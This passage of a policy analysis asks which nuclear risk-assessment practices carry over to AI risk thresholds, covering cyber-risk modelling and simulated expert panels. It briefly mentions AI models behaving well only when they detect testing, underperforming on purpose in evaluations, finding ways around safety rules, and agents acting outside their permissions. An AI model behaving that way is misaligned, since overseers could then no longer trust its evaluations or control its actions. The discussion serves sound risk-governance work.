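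The state laws also set incident thresholds. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. These reports could eventually form the kind of event record that nuclear analysts use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to setting a risk threshold. Its signatories agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm, estimate the probability and severity of that harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, cite the code as an explicit call for such modelling. But the estimates may be qualitative,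 signatories define their own risk tiers, and the code sets no maximum probability.

| Threshold | Type | Severity | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | Capability | COVID-19 or worse | None |
| Anthropic, automated research | Capability | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Capability | "Severe harm" | None |
| Google, critical capability levels | Capability | "Severe harm" | None |
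| California's SB 53 | Harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None |
| EU code of practice | Developer's own tiers | Developer estimates it | None |
| NRC core damage limit, for comparison | Risk | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |

Some developers describe probabilities in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour without the company knowing. It supports this with four narrower claims, which rate such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training process and direct tests. As with the rain forecasters, the less evidence these claims share, the more they should lower the probability when combined.

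### A PRA procedure for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to give assessors a fuller procedure. They see two obstacles to copying the nuclear method. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers divide a power system into generators, breakers and cables. An AI system may also fail in new ways. They compare assessing AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

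Their procedure starts with a list of hazards, organised by the system's capabilities, knowledge, and access to tools and its surroundings, and by the parts of society it could affect. Assessors take one of these aspects at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from a system doing something dangerous well or something useful badly. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, using tools such as event trees and fault trees.

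For each pathway, assessors choose a severity band and a likelihood band instead of exact numbers. When assessors on a team disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates. This procedure is adapted from the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and estimate again. The results go into a report card that groups risks by type. Wisakanto and colleagues think a "mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they chose breadth over precision.

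One formula they suggest, as a related paper from the research group SaferAI describes it, is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Suppose an assessor puts the first probability between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.01. Their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but the range is still wide even though each estimate spans only a factor of ten.

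### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI has gone further toward numbers. Its method paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explains how to estimate the risk of one scenario without AI and then with it. For cybercrime the calculation is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

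Suppose that 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate and increases the number of groups by 50%, the attempts per group by 20% and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage rises about fourfold, to nearly $40 million, although none of the four factors more than doubled.

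To succeed, an attacker has to complete every step in a chain, such as getting into a network and then gaining higher privileges. Analysts therefore calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success in the earlier ones. For the world without AI, they use historical data. To test whether expert review would catch errors in these figures, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

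Experts then estimate how each factor would change with AI of a given ability. The team describes ability by the hardest task that a model can reliably solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. One benchmark, Cybench, has 40 hacking exercises, and another, BountyBench, has 40 real software vulnerabilities. An expert might judge how likely a criminal group is to succeed at one step if its AI can solve a particular exercise and all the easier ones. The team had already tried this for a single factor, using Cybench scores, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

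### What the cyber experts answered

In the main application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by a powerful state. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part, and were asked about one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each of about 50 questions, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The NRC's pipe-break panelists, by contrast, had to fit their ranges to fixed percentiles. The experts then discussed the results in a workshop run by experienced forecasters and answered again. A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

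The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert, perhaps without noticing, gave a value that was one third of the figure for a world without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

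The team also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as people aware of disagreement might. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The correlation measures how experts respond to their peers, and the team notes that the whole group could still be far from the truth.

A computer combines the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing all the factors from that expert's distributions, multiplying them and repeating. This gives the mixture distribution, with every expert weighted equally. Keeping each expert's answers together changes the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave two factors unchanged and another thinks it will multiply each by ten. The mixture mean is (1 + 100)/2, or about 50. Averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying would give 5.5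 × 5.5, or about 30.

The mean of the combined human estimates was above the 75th percentile. A lognormal distribution has this property when its error factor exceeds about 9, so the spread is comparable to that of many nuclear estimates and far smaller than the pipe-break panel's spread for the largest breaks. But ransomware attacks happen constantly, so the experts started from an observed rate and judged how AI would change it. That is easier than estimating the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened, for which there is no observed rate.

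### Language models as simulated experts

Nine scenarios would need thousands of human answers, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make most of the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and by at most 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the team multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' numbers as with the model's.

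The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than people did, perhaps because all five came from the same model. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would add less risk than one able to solve only an easier task. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, they estimated that attacks did less damage with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. They explained this partly by saying that unreliable tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. The estimates were also lower because the simulated experts replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean.

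In the other seven scenarios, estimated risk rose. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism. The results also go out of date quickly. The best models in the study solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. When models can solve a whole benchmark, it no longer shows which is more capable, and analysts have to ask experts about a harder one.

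The method has gaps that a nuclear analyst would recognise. The model assigns no probability to attack routes that the team left out, which is an example of completeness uncertainty. The estimates describe uncertainty about averages, so the method paper warns that the method probably understates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and recommends modelling those risks separately. The model also ignores some links between factors, such as the way a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

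*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate simulated expert panels and cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. SaferAI had earlier found that its own simulated experts closely matched one of two groups of human experts, which implies that the human groups differed from each other.

### Who should set a numerical limit

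Researchers who favour numerical limits want someone other than the developer to set them. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits fixed in advance. Policymakers would decide how much risk is tolerable. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. They want more research on AI systems that developers could prove safe, because current AI systems are too opaque for firm guarantees.

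In their method paper, Murray and colleagues explain how a general limit could apply to one scenario. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add $10 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, and one scenario accounts for 5% of that crime, so its share of the limit is $500 million. If an AI model without safeguards would add $3 billion, the developer has to show that its safeguards prevent at least five-sixths of the extra damage. They also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, they know something in their risk model was wrong, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

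In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought that regulators should ultimately define acceptable risk, and that risk estimates should inform decisions more directly if they became more reliable.

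The following hypothetical figures show how this would work if a company decided that its model must not more than double the expected damage in a scenario:

| Hardest benchmark task the model can solve | Damage compared with no AI, human panel | Damage compared with no AI, simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 8 times | 1.8 times |
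| 5 | 30 times | 2.5 times |

The company would set its capability threshold at task 3 if it used the human panel's estimate, and at task 5 if it used the simulated panel's. Its staff would then only have to test which tasks a new model can solve. The threshold would still depend on the disputed estimate, but the company would not have to reopen the dispute for every release.

In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods and terms with poorly defined alternatives, and so weakened the thresholds that military and other safety-critical systems have to meet. They want AI in such systems to meet the existing standards, and they want the public, not developers, to decide through democratic deliberation how much harm is acceptable. On their view, a company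 that sets its own risk limit and derives a capability threshold from it is still making a decision that belongs to the public.

Anthropic agrees that outsiders should eventually judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. But it wants them to judge arguments, because it thinks nobody can yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It concedes that, under this approach, developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. Touzet and colleagues reply that an argument for safety is no substitute for a risk model, because a developer can make such an argument without searching for every route to harm or estimating how likely each one is.

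## Testing each nuclear practice on AI thresholds

Each nuclear practice depends on some condition that reactors meet. The practice carries over to AI if AI systems meet the same condition, or if regulators can create it.

| Nuclear practice | Condition that makes it work for reactors | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the limit first | Undisputed death rates supply the limit, and the number of plants changes slowly | Carries over with changes |
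| A substitute measure early in the accident chain | Almost every severe accident damages the core before it harms the public | Carries over with changes |
| Bayesian updating on exposure | Analysts can count reactor-years, and plants change slowly | Does not carry over for catastrophes |
| Precursor reporting | Owners have to report failures, and the regulator can check | Carries over |
| Elicitation by parts | Engineers can list the parts and how each one fails | Carries over with changes |
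| Evaluating rival models before combining them | Outsiders can examine the models and the data | Carries over with changes |
| Showing several averages | Experts are willing to give numbers | Carries over |
| Bounding | The hardware limits how bad an event can be | Does not carry over for general-purpose systems |
| Defence in depth | Layers mostly fail independently, and engineers can test them | Carries over with changes |
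| A clause that reopens the limit | The regulator can order changes to a plant it has already licensed | Carries over with changes |

A hypothetical case helps to test several of these practices. A regulator wants an AI system to cause catastrophes less often than 10⁻⁴ times a year. One group of specialists estimates 10⁻⁶, because they think the system is not capable enough to cause one. Another group estimates 10⁻², because they think it is capable enough and hard to control. If the regulator gives the high view a weight of w, the mean reaches the limit when

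w = (limit − low) / (high − low) = (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶) / (10⁻² − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1%

The system therefore fails unless the regulator is about 99% sure that the high view is wrong.

In one real dispute about AI, the gap was much smaller, though still more than a hundredfold. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from both sides. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12%. Spread evenly over the 76 years from 2024, these figures come to about 3 × 10⁻³ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. They cover all AI instead of one system, but they too lie on either side of 10⁻⁴, and the break-even weight on the worried group's figure is about 3%.

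### Fixing the limit first

The NRC could set its safety goals before experts agreed on how often reactor cores melt, because it derived the goals from ordinary death rates. An AI regulator can use the same statistics. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give other precedents. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ a year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. US aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes the NRC's core-melt figure as a model and says that the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, assigns no specific tolerance for AI. The paper calls the NRC's figure a requirement, but for existing plants it is only a guideline.

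The NRC's goals let a nuclear plant add 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year to its neighbours' risk of sudden death. Suppose a regulator applied the same limit to all AI systems together, for everyone in the world. A catastrophe that killed one person in a thousand worldwide could then happen once in 2,000 years, or one that killed everybody once in two million years. People can debate whether this limit is too strict or too lax without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

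The practice needs changes because regulators have no obvious unit to apply the limit to. If each system is allowed 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year and fifty systems are in use, the total allowed rate is one catastrophe every 200 years, and that rate doubles if the number of systems doubles. A limit on all systems together would avoid this, but regulators would then have to divide it among developers.

The limit also has to be absolute. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds over a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the baseline rises with each release and nobody notices the total risk growing. If each release may add 10% to the previous one's risk, thirty releases can multiply the risk by 17. The NRC avoids this problem by limiting both the increase from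 a change and the total after it.

AI harm also has no clear upper limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite, and multiplying probability by severity no longer distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one. It recommends the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". But this principle alone does not solve the problem. As Touzet and colleagues explain, it requires safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. The core damage limit suggests a better answer because it caps the frequency of a defined event without multiplying by severity. An AI regulator could set a separate frequency limit for each severity class and apply the British principle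 below those limits.

### A substitute measure early in the accident chain

Core damage is a useful proxy for deaths because nearly all severe reactor accidents involve it, and analysts can estimate a rough upper limit on the chance that it kills someone living nearby. AI developers' capability thresholds have a similar purpose, but the chance that a capability leads to harm depends heavily on who can use the model and how.

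In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to allow for this. They estimate the expected harm from a capability and multiply it by a number for the release conditions. The multiplier is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's own service. It is lower if only vetted customers can, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If a capability would cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ catastrophes a year at a multiplier of 1, it would cause 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year at a multiplier of 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a multiplier of 10. The last figure is over the limit in the hypothetical case. A threshold based only on the capability would give the same result for all three releases.

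Nuclear regulators accepted a similar weakness, since a plant on a crowded site could meet the core damage limit and still miss the health objectives. The population around a plant changes slowly, but the chance that an AI capability leads to harm can change within months of release, even if the developer does nothing, because criminals get better tools or hospitals fail to patch their software.

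A closer equivalent of core damage would be an event between the capability and any public harm, such as the theft of a model, or an AI agent acting outside its permissions for an hour without anyone stopping it. People can count such events, and a regulator can limit their frequency. If at most 1% of thefts led to a catastrophe, a limit of 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year would allow one theft in a hundred years. Specialists would dispute the 1%, but they would be arguing about one step instead of the whole chain. This would not work for every danger. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues found no single path to harm to measure, so they compare the speed of AI progress with its past trend.

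### Bayesian updating on exposure

Updating on experience requires a count of trials that resemble each other and a rate that stays roughly constant. Suppose that the regulator in the hypothetical case starts with equal weights on the two views and waits. Each year without a catastrophe counts slightly against the high view. The weight on it falls to the break-even level of 1% after

ln(100) / 10⁻² ≈ 460 system-years

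Ten developers with one system each would need 46 years to accumulate 460 system-years. If each running copy counted as a trial, 100,000 copies would supply 460 copy-years in under two days. Counting copies this way would be a mistake if the danger came from a flaw they all share, because a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances would stay hidden in all of them. Anterola and colleagues instead count attempted attacks per year. This is a sensible unit for misuse, though outsiders never see most attempts, and it does not apply to a system that causes harm without an attacker.

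Developers also replace their systems before much experience builds up. Suppose that experience with AI loses half its relevance every six months. A fleet of ten systems can then never accumulate more than

10 × 0.5 / ln(2) ≈ 7.2 system-years

of relevant experience, however long it runs. It will never reach 460.

Nuclear analysts also pooled data from different reactors, whose pipes changed over time. Successive AI models share training methods and safeguards, so experience with older models has some value. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. But that bound comes from a period when AI gave attackers less help, so it provides little evidence about the risk from the next model.

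Updating can work for common harms such as fraud and computer crime, because they happen often enough to reveal a change within a year. Even for these harms, the total is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024.

### Precursor reporting

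Cracks and leaks became useful evidence because plant owners had to look for and record them. Comparable AI records would cover stolen models, failed safeguards, and agents that acted against instructions without doing harm.

Few such records exist. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that nobody documents near misses well. Records often show that an incident happened but not which AI abilities contributed, and the standard public lists of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI helped exploit them. The new state laws require developers to report critical incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues describe most monitoring after release as voluntary and fragmented.

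Developers hold most of the evidence and may have reasons to keep it private. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer often chooses and pays its outside assessor, decides what the assessor may examine, and can sometimes stop the assessor from publishing a bad result. Similarly, reactor owners have always known more than anyone else about their own plants. TEPCO, for example, held its 2008 tsunami calculations for about three years before showing them to the regulator. Nuclear regulators dealt with this knowledge gap through inspections and legal duties to report. Ziosi and colleagues list similar proposals for AI, under which regulators could assign assessors from a rotating list, pay them from a common fund, and give them a legal right to publish critical findings.

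Precursor reporting therefore carries over. Regulators don't have to agree on the frequency of catastrophes before they require reports, and the reports are useful whichever group turns out to be right. But regulators should be careful about treating a clean record as evidence of safety. The experts at the workshop worried that models can recognise when someone is testing them. Unlike a pipe, which has the same cracks whether or not anyone inspects it, a model could behave well only under observation, and it would then produce few precursors.

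### Elicitation by parts

The NRC's pipe-break panel could divide the cooling system into pipes, materials and types of damage. Analysts can similarly divide cyberattacks into steps, because security specialists share a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any number.

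Dividing a problem into parts can also lead to errors, because AI abilities tend to improve together. Suppose an attack has five steps, and there is a 20% chance that a new model is very good at all of them, in which case each step succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise, each succeeds 10% of the time.

| Calculation | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Average for one step (26%), multiplied five times | 0.12% |
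| Average of the two cases, each calculated separately | 12% |

The first calculation is wrong by a factor of a hundred, although its estimate for each step is correct. PRA analysts make the same mistake when they multiply the average failure rates of two identical valves. The mistake is harder to avoid in AI, where almost everything may depend on the model's general ability. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairs that could be linked and ten quantities have 45, and that most current risk models assume there are no links. Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full abilities, because they do not try hard enough or because the model underperforms on purpose. Murray and colleagues say this error would lower the estimates in all their scenarios at once and could matter more than any other input. Analysts should therefore ask experts about the shared cause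 first, and then about each step given that cause.

AI researchers can test some expert estimates by giving volunteers an AI model and measuring how much it helps with one step of a task. The pipe specialists had no comparable test, because nobody can break a hundred full-size reactor pipes to check a panel's estimate. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such AI experiments and compare them with the results. The comparison would at least show which experts deserve more weight.

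Using AI models as simulated experts is more doubtful. Jackson and colleagues call it circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system they are meant to assess. Simulated experts could help with cheap first drafts, but a regulator should not base a limit on their estimates.

### Evaluating rival models before combining them

The SSHAC process requires experts to examine every serious model before weighting any. Its closest counterpart in AI is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, reported in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The exercise brought opposing camps together, but they debated forecasts, and no integrator was responsible for a final distribution.

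AI specialists disagree about how AI could cause harm, as well as how likely that harm is. Jackson and colleagues say that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail, and that this assumption fits AI poorly. One specialist may calculate risk from the number of attackers and their success rate, while another may think the main danger is a system that pursues its own goals, in which case there are no attackers to count.

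Seismic experts disagreed about models too. They drew different source zones and used different ground-motion models, and in Japan they disagreed about whether large earthquakes could originate off the coast of Fukushima. A logic tree handled such disputes by giving each model a branch, so disagreement about mechanisms is not enough to rule the process out for AI. But Livermore and EPRI still used the same overall calculation, adding up the shaking from earthquakes at every magnitude and distance. An AI panel would need a different calculation for each branch, and for some branches nobody has written one that others accept.

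Jackson and colleagues suggest building several separate risk models and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Where the models disagree, analysts learn which assumptions matter most. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order, which is enough to decide what to do first but not whether a system meets a limit. Forecasters can also weight their models by past accuracy, because they find out every day whether it rained, but models of AI catastrophe have no such record.

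The process carries over to AI with two changes. Organisers have to recruit proponents who believe in different mechanisms, including people who think the danger is negligible, and developers have to take part as resource experts, supplying test results and answering questions. If developers keep their evidence private, the panel can evaluate only what has been published. A full Level 4 study would probably be out of date before it ended, so the lower levels suit AI better.

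### Showing several averages

Averaging requires only numbers, so a regulator can report several averages as easily for AI as for pipes. The next table shows the results of applying different rules to the hypothetical case.

| Rule | Combined frequency per year | Cut needed to reach 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 10⁻⁴ | None, as the system is exactly at the limit |
| Arithmetic mean, 10% weight on the high view | 10⁻³ | 10-fold |
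| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 5 × 10⁻³ | 50-fold |
| Bounding, using the highest credible estimate | 10⁻² | 100-fold |

With geometric averaging, the regulator would conclude that the system is at the limit, because the two estimates are equally far from it on a logarithmic scale. Almost any safeguard would then make the system acceptable. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, the system would pass easily, even though nobody had found new evidence against the high estimate.

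The geometric mean of experts' estimates is much harder to defend for AI thresholds than for pipe breaks. For a pipe break, a regulator might argue that the experts' errors are like scatter in repeated measurements. But when specialists disagree about the mechanism, the true frequency is probably close to one view or the other, and a value in the middle may be the least likely.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects to relying on any single probability, because it does not show how much of the estimate rests on evidence. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Someone might reasonably estimate the probability of a star at one-third. But the visible star directly supports only one-sixth, and the two blank sides limit the probability to at most four-sixths. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility.

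Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 reports no ignorance, and one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 reports almost total ignorance, yet both answers can correspond to a probability of 25%. Regulators should ask for this breakdown, because ignorance is a reason to pay for research and strong evidence of danger is a reason to stop. But they still need a separate rule for how to act when ignorance is high.

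### Bounding

Engineers could design emergency cooling for a break of the largest pipe because they could identify that pipe. A general-purpose AI system has no obvious equivalent. Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why no one can write a finite list of accidents that such a system should withstand: people can use it for countless purposes and it may have unexpected abilities; it can find ways around safety rules; and nobody can test the worst failures directly.

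Even the nuclear bound rested partly on a judgment about probability, since regulators left out a rupture of the reactor vessel as too improbable. An AI regulator could use the same kind of judgment to choose some severe scenarios as fixed tests. Touzet and colleagues describe such tests in other industries. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, and banks must survive a hypothetical recession. An AI developer might have to show that its safeguards hold when an attacker has a stolen employee password and one monitoring system is down. These tests are useful minimum requirements, but passing them does not limit the harm a system could do in other scenarios.

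Risk models do not give an upper bound either. Jackson and colleagues warn that most cover only some of the possible scenarios, so they give a lower bound on the total risk, while a threshold needs an upper bound. If the scenarios in a model add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year and make up a fifth of the total risk, the total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit of 10⁻⁴. The system would be within the limit if they made up nine-tenths, and nobody knows which share is right. The European code of practice requires a safety margin for such uncertainties, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' thresholds often leave it out.

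A regulator can also bound the frequency estimate, rather than the accident itself, by acting on the highest credible estimate. In the hypothetical case, this requires a 100-fold cut, only twice what the equal-weight mean requires, because the mean of two estimates this far apart is about half the higher one. The difficulty is deciding which estimates are credible, because a third specialist's estimate of 10⁻¹ would raise the required cut to 1,000-fold if the regulator accepted it.

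Bounding the worst case works for an AI system that developers confine tightly. For example, a program that can only label X-rays can still do serious harm, but doctors can describe the worst it could do.

### Defence in depth against a hazard that adapts

To meet the limit at equal weights, safeguards have to reduce the frequency about 50-fold under both views. Two layers that each fail one time in ten would reduce it 100-fold if they failed independently. But suppose that in some fraction c of cases, one weakness defeats both layers together. The chance that both fail is then

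c + (1 − c) × 0.01

If c is 5%, the reduction is only 17-fold. To reach 50-fold, c has to be about 1% or less.

Earthquakes create the same problem for reactors, but with AI the hazard can respond to the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues note that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, which soon makes cybersecurity models based on past data obsolete. An AI system may also find its own way around a rule. A pump that passes its test this month will probably work next month, but a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests at release may stop far fewer after people have spent a month looking for gaps.

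Layers of defense are still useful against intelligent opponents. Banks and armies rely on them, and an attacker who has to defeat several layers has more chances to make a mistake that someone notices. The layers should be as different as possible. If one AI model monitors another of the same design, both may have the same blind spot. A laboratory that checks its customers before selling them dangerous material adds a layer that does not depend on any AI developer.

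The safeguards also have to achieve the 50-fold cut if the high view is right. Suppose they reduce the frequency 1,000-fold if the low view is right, but only 5-fold if the high view is right, because a system that is hard to control is also good at evading safeguards. The mean at equal weights is then 10⁻³, ten times the limit, and the larger reduction under the low view does almost nothing to lower it. A developer should therefore test its safeguards under the most worried experts' assumptions, and repeat the tests after release. With those changes, defence in depth carries over to AI, and it is probably the most useful practice when experts cannot agree on a frequency.

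### Reopening the limit

The NRC's proposed pipe-break rule would have let the agency change the transition size if new evidence raised the estimated frequency of breaks. An AI regulator needs such a clause more and has to use it faster. Jackson and colleagues say attack and defence methods both change from month to month, and workshop participants doubted that the people who build risk models have the resources to keep up.

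Modest evidence can change a decision. Suppose the regulator in the hypothetical case starts with a weight of 0.5% on the high view. The mean is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the system passes. Then a test produces a result that is four times as likely if the high view is right. The weight rises to about 2%, the mean rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the system fails.

Regulators should keep the tolerable frequency fixed and revise only what they derive from it, such as the capability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, because developers could reasonably complain that they cannot plan around a limit that moves every few months. Developers would also know in advance what starts a review, such as a new model, access to new tools, or a serious precursor. Regulators should be able to tighten the derived limits quickly but loosen them only slowly. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a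 weaker threshold, the others come under pressure to match it, so a review clause that made loosening as easy as tightening would tend to lower standards.

The NRC spent more than a decade on its pipe-break rule and then dropped it. At that pace, an AI threshold would be obsolete several times over. A regulator could let a developer's permission lapse after a fixed period unless the developer renews its case, so that slow rulemaking does not leave an outdated threshold in force.

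Reopening also works only if someone can still change the system. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, or add safeguards to it, overnight, which is much easier than rebuilding part of a reactor. Once people have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the regulator can recall it. The clause does not work for those models, so any margin for a mistaken estimate has to be in place before release.
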